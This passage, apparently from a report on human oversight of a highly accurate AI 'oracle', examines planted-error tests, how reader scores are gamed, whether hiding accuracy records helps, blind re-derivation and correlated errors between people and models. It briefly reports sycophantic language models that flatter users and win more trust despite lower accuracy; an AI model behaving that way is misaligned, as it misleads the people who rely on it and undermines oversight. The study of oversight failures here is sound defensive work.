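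A manager can't fairly compare two readers' scores unless their planted errors were about equally hard. Giving every reader the same errors would solve this, but readers could then warn each other. Assigning errors at random is safer, though a reader who sees only 15 may still get an unusually hard set.

Repeated tests do show that some people are easier to fool than others. SC Media UK's *Research*, a news report on the same trial, says that 56% of employees clicked at least once, more than a quarter at least twice and nearly 10% at least three times. If all employees had received all ten emails and been equally likely to click, only about 18% would have clicked at least twice and 4% at least three times.

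It is less clear what to do about them. In the trial, employees who clicked received training, which Ho and colleagues found to be of limited value. Heise online reported the benefit in its headline, *Improvement of only 1.7 percent*. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of another company for 15 months and found that training people right after they failed a test did not make them more resilient and could even make them more susceptible. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) points out that this training was voluntary, so compulsory training might do better.

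*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later study of employees at a partner company, suggests that making training compulsory wouldn't help. It found that simulated phishing emails work mainly by reminding people of the threat. Employees rarely read the training material, and even the most susceptible lacked attention more than knowledge. If readers of AI answers are similar, a low score is a reason to remind a reader more often, and a course on how oracles fail may not help.

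Employers can count the people who report a suspicious email as well as those who click on it. Lain and colleagues found that employees kept reporting emails over long periods, and that their reports allowed new phishing campaigns to be detected quickly and created a manageable amount of work. In the office, one reader's flag could similarly warn colleagues who had received the same wrong answer, but individual scores don't measure this benefit.

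### How readers can raise their scores without improving

The easiest way to get a high score is to flag more answers. The reader then catches more planted errors but also raises many more false alarms.

Screeners differ widely in how readily they raise an alarm. In Hofer and Schwaninger's study of cabin baggage screening, some screeners never raised an alarm on a bag without a planted image, while one did so on 19% of such bags. Two screeners with the same hit rate could therefore differ greatly in ability.

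Airports find this hard to correct because many alarms are not mistakes. A screener may stop a bag for a large bottle of water, for example. Screeners of hold baggage never see the bags themselves, so the software in Hofer and Schwaninger's study could also show them invented images of harmless bags. Half of the planted images showed harmless bags, which let the airport count false alarms directly.

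The office has an easier task, because nearly all of its real answers are correct. If a reader flags one and the investigation finds nothing wrong, the office can count that as a false alarm. It can then use the reader's hit and false alarm rates to calculate sensitivity (d′) and criterion. Each reader handles 500 real answers a year, which is enough to estimate the false alarm rate reasonably well. The hit rate is less certain because it is based on few planted errors. For a reader who catches 12 of 15 planted errors and wrongly flags 2.3% of correct answers, d′ could be from about 2.1 to 3.5.

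A score can also overstate how many real errors a reader stops, because the reader may drop a correct flag. Buser and colleagues warn that when the system tells screeners that a suspicious bag contains no planted image, they may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. A reader who flags a real error could make the same mistake on seeing the message "not a planted error". If readers dropped a quarter of these flags, someone who flagged 80% of real errors would stop only 60%. The office could prevent this by sending every flagged answer that contains no planted error to someone else to investigate, without asking the reader to decide again.

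Readers who know that their scores affect their pay or their jobs have more reason to game them, for example by sharing the planted errors they find. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an employer could supplement the score by checking whether readers spend less time on each review while approving just as much, whether they disagree with the system less often as they tire, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. Each of these checks adds to the surveillance, and readers can fake some of the signs, for instance by leaving a document open while they do something else. Mitchell and colleagues also propose removing targets for the amount of work approved, since these reward readers for not looking closely.

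The office can avoid much of the surveillance by keeping individual results private. Managers would see only the pooled score, the one that 299 planted errors can measure well. The software could still show each reader their own results and send them a private reminder after five misses in a row. Managers couldn't reward or punish readers for their individual scores, but they also couldn't step in if a reader ignored the reminders.

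## Does hiding the system's accuracy record make readers more careful?

Hiding a good record can make readers somewhat more careful, but it can also keep them from noticing that a system has become unreliable. The effect depends on whether an organisation hides an overall accuracy figure (such as "99.9% correct"), the outcome of each past answer, or the fact that an AI system wrote the answers. None of the experiments below tested a system over a run of answers as long and as nearly perfect as the office's oracle would produce.

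### Withholding the accuracy figure

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then switch to it. The researchers told some people nothing about the model's accuracy and told others that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. Everyone saw the same model predictions.

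During the first 20 tasks, people told the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than the rest. Those told nothing about its accuracy behaved much like those told 60% or 70%, so withholding a high figure did reduce reliance. But the study measured how often people followed the model, not how closely they examined its predictions, so those who relied on it less may simply have ignored more of its good advice.

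The stated figure also mattered less once people had some experience of the model. After 20 tasks, everyone saw a screen showing that the model had been right on 80% of them. The stated figure explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's prediction before the screen, and 1.4% afterwards. In a later experiment with 1,042 people, Yin and colleagues found that the accuracy people observed affected how much they relied on the model, whether the stated figure was 50% or 90%.

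The wording of the accuracy figure may also matter. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a study of people trying to detect deception, found that stating any accuracy figure raised trust in the model, even when the figure was 50%. Explaining the 50% as a frequency removed almost all of this effect. An office that publishes a figure might therefore do better to write "about 10 of last year's 10,000 answers were wrong" than "99.9% accurate", although nobody seems to have tested this with errors this rare.

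### Withholding the outcome of each answer

The best argument for hiding outcomes comes from research on rare targets. Caruso and colleagues' meta-analysis compared studies that gave no feedback with studies in which people learned after every item whether they had been right. People were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, and this shift was about one standard deviation larger with item-by-item feedback (b = −0.97, 95% confidence interval −1.86 to −0.08).

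This is probably because, when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. People learn from it that targets are scarce, so they demand more evidence before reporting one. A reader in the office who got feedback on all 500 answers they receive in a year would be told 499 or 500 times that the oracle was right.

The estimate is uncertain because it compares separate studies that also differed in other ways, and because it was one of only two reliable results among 24 similar analyses, where chance alone would produce about one. But the meta-analysis set out to test this effect, and direct experiments support it. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards, recognising cancerous blood cells and matching unfamiliar faces, in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only if they received feedback. The blood cell experiment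 found this in experts as well as novices.

Summaries may do less harm than immediate feedback. Studies that reported results only after a block of items did not differ reliably from those that gave no feedback (b = 0.14, interval −0.27 to 0.55). However, all six estimates with block feedback came from one publication, so this is weak support for replacing immediate feedback with a monthly report.

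Most offices would gain little by hiding outcomes, because their readers rarely learn them anyway. Similarly, Caruso and colleagues argue that laboratory studies with constant feedback may exaggerate how reluctant people become in real work, where feedback is scarce.

### A good record followed by a false answer

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether learning the correct answers affects how people respond to an AI system's arguments. Students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student was very sure of (95% confident on average). The researchers chose at random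 which students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

The table shows how many students accepted the false fifth answer.

| | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the outcomes | 67% | 21% |
| Did not learn the outcomes | 38% | 48% |

The office is most worried about a false answer that follows a good record. In that case, hiding outcomes cut acceptance from 67% to 38%. Jones and colleagues did not register this comparison in advance, but each group had at least 39 students, so chance would rarely produce such a wide gap.

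The other column shows that hiding outcomes can make readers less careful. Students who never learned that the model had misled them four times accepted its next falsehood 48% of the time, compared with 21% for those who knew.

Suppose both effects were the same size in the office. Hiding outcomes would then stop readers from accepting about 2.9 of the oracle's ten errors each year. But if a faulty update made the oracle wrong 10% of the time for a month, it would produce about 83 errors, and hiding outcomes would lead readers to accept about 22 more of them, cancelling nearly eight years of benefit. This estimate is too high, because the students had seen a model that was wrong every time, and readers would react less strongly to one that was wrong one time in ten. If they reacted a fifth as strongly, hiding outcomes during that month would still cancel about a year and a half of benefit.

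Hiding outcomes also seems to help only readers who already have a firm view. In two earlier experiments, the student was unsure about the fifth question, and the model argued for the right answer about half the time. A model with a good record persuaded 95% of students who had learned the outcomes and 90% of those who had not. People usually consult an oracle because they don't know the answer, so the office's readers will often be unsure too.

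Hiding outcomes doesn't make people suspicious either. In a study by Jones and colleagues, students' trust in the model was high from the first conversation and fell only when they learned that it had been wrong. The researchers had expected students to start out wary and gain trust as the model proved reliable. Without feedback, students were about as easy to persuade in later conversations as in the first. All of this happened over five short conversations, so it doesn't show what years of hidden or visible outcomes would do.

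### How readers judge a system without its record

Readers who don't know how often a system is right still form an opinion of it. Three experiments suggest they judge it partly by how often it agrees with them.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, used the same speed-dating task with 301 people. The first 20 cases were ones that people tend to judge confidently, though not always correctly. The model was right on 70% of these cases for every participant, but the researchers designed it to agree with most people's predictions on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. Participants were not told any of the outcomes.

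In the next ten cases, people relied more on the model if it had agreed with them more, whether it was right or wrong. They also thought it was more accurate, although its accuracy was the same. In another experiment with 402 people, disagreement was most damaging when a person felt sure of their own prediction and had mostly agreed with the model on other cases they felt sure about.

If an oracle corrects a reader's mistake and nobody tells the reader who was right, the correction looks like an error, and the oracle can lose the reader's trust. A false answer that fits what the reader already believes can increase that trust, and it is also the kind of error the reader is least likely to check.

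Lu and Yin repeated the experiment with 466 people and told them, after the first 20 of the 30 cases, that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of those 20. After that, the model's accuracy affected how much people relied on it, but its earlier agreement with them had no reliable effect overall. This is perhaps the strongest argument for disclosure, because hiding the figure leaves readers to judge the model by how often it agrees with them, which is a worse guide.

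The problem may be greater with language models, which can adapt their answers to please the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people had more confidence in the capability and reliability of a model that flattered them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared several versions of a model, including one instructed to put accuracy before agreement. In a benchmark test where users pushed back on its answers, this version was right 81.9% of the time, and the model without special instructions was right 59.6% of the time. People who used both for everyday tasks rated the more accurate one less trustworthy. If an office hid the accuracy record and chose an oracle by asking its readers which they trusted, it could easily choose the less accurate one.

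### Does knowing an aid's reliability improve performance?

Studies of military and industrial equipment have generally supported telling operators how reliable it is. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research in which operators who knew nothing about an aid's reliability formed unrealistic expectations of it, while those who knew its reliability relied on it more appropriately.

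Their own experiment was less encouraging. Seventy people looked for mines in sonar images with the help of software that was right 83% of the time. The researchers changed the software's false alarm rate on images without mines from 12% to 24%, or from 24% to 12%, and adjusted its miss rate to keep its overall accuracy the same. They told only half the participants about these rates.

Participants who didn't know the rates became more willing to report a mine when the software raised more false alarms. Those who did know kept a steadier threshold for reporting one and trusted the software more, but they were no better at telling mines from other objects. Knowing how an aid tends to fail can therefore keep people's threshold steadier without helping them recognise the aid's individual mistakes. Both groups were also slightly less accurate with the software than in a later session without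 it.

Readers in the office can likewise use an accuracy figure to judge roughly how much checking is worthwhile, but they can't use it to find which of 1,000 answers is wrong.

### Hiding who wrote the answer

Hiding the source of an answer could also keep readers from trusting it because of the system's good record. In a fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, language models persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, and a good record helped the models more than it helped the humans. But the models and the humans also argued differently, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap would disappear if readers didn't know whether an adviser was a model or a human.

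An office can hide an answer's source only from a verifier who also checks answers written by staff. Someone who types a question into an oracle knows where the answer came from. Suppose half the answers a verifier checks come from colleagues who make one error in 100. Errors would then appear in 0.55% of the answers, more than five times the oracle's own rate of 0.1%, which might keep the verifier more alert. However, the colleagues would make ten of every eleven errors, and a verifier who couldn't tell the sources apart would spend only half the available time on their answers. The office would probably do better to reveal the source and have the verifier concentrate on the colleagues' work.

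### Can a record stay hidden?

People who use an oracle every day form their own impression of its accuracy, and with a very reliable oracle that impression may be too favourable. The chance that a reader receives no wrong answers among 500 is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. So about 12 of the office's 20 readers would receive no errors in a year, and some of the others would not notice the errors they received. Hiding the 99.9% figure from readers who have never noticed an error would remove a reminder that the oracle can be wrong.

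Readers can also learn something about a system's accuracy without any feedback. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who never learned the outcomes still said that the model that had always been right made fewer errors than the one that had always been wrong (3.0 compared with 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but this did not change how easily the model persuaded them at the end. In an office, readers would also hear about errors from colleagues and about high test scores from the company selling the oracle.

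The law also sometimes limits what an organisation can hide. The European Union's AI Act sets special requirements for high-risk systems, including those that help select job applicants. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) lists the relevant articles: Article 13 on the information a system's provider must give to the organisation using it, Article 14 on human oversight, and Article 15 on accuracy. Article 15 requires the provider to state the system's levels of accuracy, and how it measured them, in the instructions for use.

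These instructions go to the organisation, and the Act does not require it to display the figure next to every answer. But Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capabilities and limitations and stay aware of automation bias. Hiding the accuracy figure from those people would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. An oracle that only answers an office's tax questions would probably not count as high-risk.

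The Act as adopted in 2024 set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. An organisation planning around these dates would need to check which set is in force.

### Showing readers part of the record

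An office could disclose the record selectively, letting auditors see all of it and telling readers only what they need in order to check well. If the auditors found that the errors were concentrated in tax law, they could tell readers to check every tax answer without revealing how accurate the oracle was on everything else.

This has two weaknesses. The auditors may not know much themselves, since they would have to check thousands of answers to find more than a few real errors. Readers may also assume that a subject without a warning is safe. The auditors could reduce this risk by saying how many answers they had checked. If they found no errors in 50 answers on property law, for example, the true error rate could still be almost 6%.

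The office could also give feedback only on planted errors. With 299 planted errors a year, each reader would receive about 15 messages, and none about the hundreds of correct answers they had accepted. This resembles the bursts of frequent targets described earlier, and Chen and Howe's catch trials suggest that it can work even when people know about the scheme. But readers couldn't learn from these messages that the oracle itself had got worse, so the auditors would still have to watch for that.

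A more informative option is to show how confident the oracle is in each answer. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw continually updated information about its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the aid's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. Because both groups had some reliability information, the study shows that specific information is better than a general figure but doesn't test whether a general figure is better than none.

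Suppose the oracle marked 500 of its 10,000 answers as doubtful, and these included eight of the ten errors. The error rate among the doubtful answers would be 1.6%, above the threshold of about 0.85% in Lijo's example, so they would be worth checking. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 42 hours a year, compared with 833 hours for all the answers. The other two errors would be among the 9,500 answers marked as reliable, which readers would probably check even less than before. The method therefore depends on how accurately the oracle marks its wrong answers as doubtful.

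Giving readers feedback on their trust seems less useful. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) found that feedback meant to help people calibrate their trust did not make them use an automated aid more accurately, but making the aid more transparent did help.

Readers can also judge an answer by the evidence that comes with it, whatever they know about the system's record. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including the wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. An office that wants careful readers might therefore gain more from showing the relevant source passage next to each answer than from hiding the system's accuracy record.

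## When does working out the answer independently catch what a review misses?

A reader who compares an answer with its source passage is reviewing it, starting from the answer and looking for errors. An office could instead have readers write down their own answer before they see the oracle's. In independent re-derivation, the person working out the answer never sees the oracle's, and someone else compares the two.

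Working out the answer independently catches errors that a review misses when people could have answered correctly by themselves but would have accepted the oracle's wrong answer in a review. It doesn't help when they make the same mistake as the oracle, and it takes much longer than a review.

### How much does seeing the answer first matter?

Wrong advice can make people miss answers they would have found alone. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. Some had no help, and some immediately saw a suggestion from a simulated AI that identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion. These "cognitive forcing" measures were meant to make them think before accepting the advice.

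The table shows what happened on the questions where the AI was wrong.

| | Found the right ingredient | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% |

People without AI found the right ingredient about half the time, so the questions weren't impossibly hard. Cognitive forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. The three measures did not differ reliably, so this experiment gives no reason to think that deciding first works better than a short wait.

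Across all the questions, people with the AI still did better than people without it (about 56% versus 42%), because its advice was usually right. People also liked the more protective designs less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can add mental effort and reduce performance.

Professionals are also influenced by what they see first, though perhaps less strongly. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image, and the other eight recorded a diagnosis before seeing the output. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its output from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who decided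 first.

Fogliato and colleagues compared accuracy on the kinds of finding on which radiologists usually agree. When the AI was wrong about these, radiologists who decided before seeing its answer were right 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, those who decided first did slightly worse (94% compared with 96%). The groups were small, so the difference on the AI's errors could easily be chance.

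Deciding first did not take longer on average, but the radiologists who did so changed only 70 of their 10,560 decisions after using the AI. They kept about 95% of the decisions that differed from the AI's. Many of these were probably mistakes, because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists.

This would be a serious problem in the office, where the reader would be wrong in nearly every disagreement with the oracle. Re-derivation avoids it by having someone else settle the disagreement, so nobody has to decide whether to abandon an answer they have just committed to.

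### When help makes people worse at correcting the AI

A much larger study used text, including factual questions, conversations and plans written for AI agents. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. They counted the most common answer among three people as a committee's answer. Without help, the committees were right on 62.5% of the questions, and the main AI model used for comparison was right on 65.3%.

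Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In one, Anthropic's model Sonnet gave people up to three candidate answers, with reasons, in random order. In the other, Google's model Gemini split the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table shows how often committees were right on questions the model helping them had got wrong on its own.

| | Without help | With help |
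|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Questions split up by Gemini | 36.2% | 21.8% |

So people with help corrected about 40% fewer of the model's errors. But they did better on the questions the model got right, by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini. As a result, their overall accuracy hardly changed (61.7% with Sonnet and 64.5% with Gemini), and an organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would not have noticed the drop in corrections.

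Offering people alternatives didn't protect them from a convincing wrong answer. In one set of questions about deception by AI systems, people chose from a list of Sonnet's answers. When the top-ranked answer was wrong and another was right, they picked the right one only 11% of the time, which is worse than chance. Sonnet's ranking was hidden, so they must have found its top-ranked answer more persuasive for some other reason, such as the explanation that came with it.

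These comparisons don't prove that the help caused the loss. Shi and colleagues recruited people for each condition separately and could not establish that the assignment was random. The advice people saw could also differ from the answer the model gave when it worked alone. But Buçinca and colleagues found a similar pattern in a controlled experiment, which makes it more plausible that the help was the cause.

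Even without help, people corrected only about 37% of the model's errors. Shi and colleagues chose questions that both people and models often got wrong, so the share could be higher for routine office questions. It could also be lower, since the few questions that a very accurate oracle gets wrong may be unusually hard.

### Does blind verification help experts?

Fingerprint laboratories often have a second examiner verify a match, and that examiner usually knows a colleague has already declared it. In March 2004 the FBI's laboratory matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three FBI examiners agreed on the match. Mayfield was innocent, but he spent two weeks in detention before the FBI withdrew the match.

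*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2006) found that the verification stage may not have been much of a safeguard. The head of the fingerprint unit said that no verifier's disagreement had needed resolving since 2001, although the unit had made thousands of identifications in that time.

The case is weaker evidence for blind verification than it first appears. The two men's prints were extraordinarily similar, matching in as many as ten details, and an outside expert appointed by the court made the same mistake. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General did not find enough evidence to conclude that knowing the earlier verdict had biased the FBI's verifier.

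There is better evidence that the order of work misled the original examiner. After finding the ten similarities, the examiner began to see further details in the blurred print that were only in Mayfield's clear one. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General concluded that the examiner would probably have avoided this by first recording which details were visible in the blurred print. A reader could make the same mistake with an ambiguous contract clause, and could guard against it by writing down their own interpretation before reading the oracle's.

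An independent check caught the error, but the FBI dismissed the result. On 13 April, more than three weeks before the arrest, Spanish police reported that the print did not match Mayfield's. The FBI's examiners said they were absolutely confident before they had found out why the Spanish police disagreed.

Experiments on blind verification also give mixed results. In one from 2009, some fingerprint specialists saw no earlier conclusion, while others saw one that supposedly came from a report or a famous expert. The specialists who saw one made fewer errors but gave fewer definite answers, so they may simply have become more cautious. Novices were more easily influenced and tended to make errors when the suggested conclusion was wrong. Office readers who know less than the oracle about a subject may be more like the novices.

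Firearms examiners seem more willing to disagree when they don't know a colleague's verdict. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes a European study of real casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher with blind verification. The effect was stronger when the original examiner had higher professional status. But nobody knew the right answers, so the extra disagreements could have been corrections or new mistakes.

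Scurich and Albright call non-blind verification "worse than ineffective" insofar as it makes one person's conclusion look like two independent ones. In their example, an examiner wrongly declared a match in a 2023 proficiency test, and a colleague who knew the conclusion verified it without further discussion.

Breast screening provides much more data. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1,119,191 women in England. Two people read each mammogram there, and a third reader or a group settles disagreements. The table shows how often the second reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests at her first screening.

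| Original reader's decision | Second reader could see it | Second reader could not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 74.7% | 69.8% |
| No recall | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Seeing a colleague's suspicion made the second reader more likely to share it, but seeing an all-clear made no difference. If office verifiers behave the same way, hiding a colleague's "accept" may achieve little. But an oracle's answer differs from an all-clear because it also gives the reader something to believe.

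Cooper and colleagues found no clear difference in the number of cancers detected when second readers could not see the first reader's decision. With blind reading, a slightly larger share of the women recalled had cancer (22.1% compared with 20.6%). Other differences between screening centres may explain this, since first readers also recalled fewer women at the centres that used blind reading.

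Blind reading may matter more where nobody settles disagreements between readers. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study of such a system, in which blind reading detected 83% of cancers, compared with 76% for non-blind reading. Blind reading also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

### When two checkers make the same mistake

People sometimes multiply error rates to estimate how often two checkers will both miss an error. If each misses 20%, this gives 4%. But that is only correct if their mistakes are unrelated. Let m₁ and m₂ be the two miss rates and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when one person's miss says nothing about the other's. Then

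P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

When both miss rates are 20%, the square root is 0.16, so the chance that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. The table shows this chance for correlations from the studies in this section.

| Correlation (ρ) | Both miss | Share of one checker's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 80% |
| 0.11 (two fingerprint examiners) | 5.8% | 71% |
| 0.41 (people and an AI model) | 10.6% | 47% |
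| 0.5 | 12.0% | 40% |
| 0.60 (two AI models) | 13.6% | 32% |

The correlation for fingerprint examiners is an estimate based on *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*. Examiners in that study missed 8.8% of true matches, and the researchers estimated that a different examiner, checking independently, would have repeated 19% of those misses. If both examiners miss 8.8% overall, the correlation is about 0.11.

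When the same examiners re-examined the prints months later, they repeated about 30% of their own misses. A different person is therefore a better check than the same person on another day. Part of the benefit came from differences in skill. Some examiners missed far more matches than others, so a randomly chosen colleague was likely to do better than the one who made the error.

Shi and colleagues found that people's errors overlapped less with an AI model's errors than two models' errors did with each other. In their study, a person was therefore a more useful check on a model than another model of similar accuracy.

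Using models from different companies does not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. The overlap was larger between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. One model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

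Shared errors also make voting less useful. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. All 15 were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions, so an office could catch more errors by investigating every disagreement, though there would probably be a great many.

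Working separately doesn't prevent shared errors if everyone finds the same cases difficult. In 1986 Knight and Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Two people in an office could similarly rely on the same outdated tax guide or misread the same ambiguous question.

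Even when two checkers are both wrong, comparing their answers reveals an error if the answers differ. If two models each get 20% of questions wrong with a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on 13.6% of questions. If their wrong answers match in 60% of those cases, an error goes unnoticed on about 8% of questions. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so every shared error would go unnoticed.

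The correlation can also look misleadingly small when the oracle is very accurate. Suppose the oracle gets 0.1% of answers wrong and the person re-deriving them gets 5% wrong. With a correlation of only 0.07, the person would still be wrong on about half of the questions the oracle got wrong. A more useful measure is the share of the oracle's errors that people repeat. The office could estimate this by giving staff questions the oracle is known to have got wrong and counting how often they reach the same wrong answer.

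### How to re-derive an answer

An office could use the following procedure, which borrows from the recommendations made after the Mayfield case.

1. **Choose the answers.** The office picks answers where an error would be costly or where errors seem to be common, and waits for the result before acting on them. It adds some routine answers at random, so that the people doing the work can't assume there is a problem.

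2. **Remove what the oracle produced.** This includes its answer, reasoning, stated confidence and choice of sources. If the oracle found the documents, someone has to search again, because otherwise both answers could miss the same document. The question itself may also need editing. "Please confirm that the deadline is 31 March" gives the answer away.

3. **Assign the question.** It should go to someone who hasn't seen the oracle's answer and won't ask the same oracle. That person writes down an answer and the evidence for it. They shouldn't know whether anyone else is working on the question, since people may take less care when they share responsibility.

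4. **Compare the answers.** Somebody else does this, using a rule written in advance for what counts as a difference. It is worth comparing the evidence too, since two people can reach the same answer for incompatible reasons.

5. **Resolve disagreements.** A new person works out the answer without knowing which earlier answer came from the oracle. The office records the result even if the oracle was right.

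The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General proposed starting again with new examiners when a verifier refuses to confirm a fingerprint match. It worried that if the original examiner and verifier had to reach agreement, one might talk the other into it.

Checkers must see the answer for some checks, such as judging whether a summary is fair. Decoys can then keep them from knowing what verdict to expect. An FBI review team suggested one blind check per case, in which the verifier would get a decoy pair of prints along with the real one. In up to 10% of these checks, neither pair would be a declared match. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General preferred to put decoys in a small share of all verifications, because examiners might otherwise relax whenever they knew a check wasn't blind. It also wanted someone other than the original examiner to choose the decoys.

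Organisations can also use blind re-examination to look for past errors. After the Mayfield case, FBI examiners who did not know the original conclusions re-examined 16 identifications made from digital images. They confirmed all 16 and identified three more prints from the same cases. With a sample this small, though, the true error rate could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. According to slides from NIST, the US standards agency, a later review of cases more like Mayfield's also found no false matches.

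### What does it cost?

If re-deriving an answer takes half an hour, re-deriving all 10,000 of the office's answers would take 5,000 hours a year, or about two and a half people working full time. Suppose these people get 5% of answers wrong and repeat two of the oracle's ten errors. Comparing their answers with the oracle's would reveal the other eight errors, along with about 500 disagreements in which the oracle was right. Resolving all of these disagreements would take another 254 hours, at half an hour each. The total would be about 657 hours for each error caught.

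Breast screening takes a similarly large effort for each case found. According to *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a second reader who worked blind through 99,013 mammograms added 82 cancers to the 616 already found, or one for about every 1,200 extra readings. The second reader also recalled 530 women who turned out not to have cancer. Catching a missed cancer can easily justify this much work, but catching a routine office error usually can't.

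Re-derivation takes much less time if the office knows where to look. If all ten errors are among 100 answers on tax law, re-deriving those answers takes 50 hours and resolving the disagreements takes about six. Catching eight errors would then take about seven hours per error, less than the ten hours lost to an escaped error in Lijo's example.

Re-deriving a random sample of answers would be a poor way to find errors. Doing this for 300 answers would take 150 hours a year, about as long as writing 299 planted errors, and would catch a real error only about once every four years. A targeted batch still includes some random answers to keep people from guessing why they received a question.

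As a compromise, the office's oracle could show the reader the relevant passages and reveal its answer only after the reader has written one down. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on an AI system more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. Showing the passages saves the time of a second search, but the reader could still be misled if the oracle left out an important document.

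### Answers that nobody can work out again

Working out an answer independently requires someone who can answer the question, and the oracle may be better at that than anyone in the office. If the people doing this got 40% of the answers wrong, their answers would differ from the oracle's about 4,000 times a year, almost always because of their own mistakes.

People may still be able to check part of an answer, such as a calculation or whether a cited rule exists, but this works badly if the important problem lies outside the parts they check. Shi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues in which an AI system split the task of detecting deception into smaller questions. The approach failed completely because the smaller questions were about the topic of a conversation, and none were about whether the AI assistant in it was behaving suspiciously.

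Some answers are much easier to check than to find. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer in a minute, without needing to know who found the numbers or whether that person is honest.

Machine-checked proof extends this idea to long mathematical arguments. The author writes each statement and step in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks that every step follows from the stated assumptions by fixed rules, rejecting the proof if any step fails. An oracle's past accuracy and the persuasiveness of its explanation don't affect the result. The part of the program that makes the final decision can be small enough for specialists to inspect closely.

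Somebody still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original question. An oracle could correctly prove a slightly different claim, such as one that leaves out an awkward case. Independent work is useful here too, because two people could separately translate the question into the formal language and then test whether their versions are equivalent.

This method can't settle most of the office's questions. A program could prove that a tax bill follows from a formal version of the tax rules and a list of the client's income, but not that the formal rules match the law or that the client has declared everything.

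## Do second checkers and rotation keep scrutiny up?

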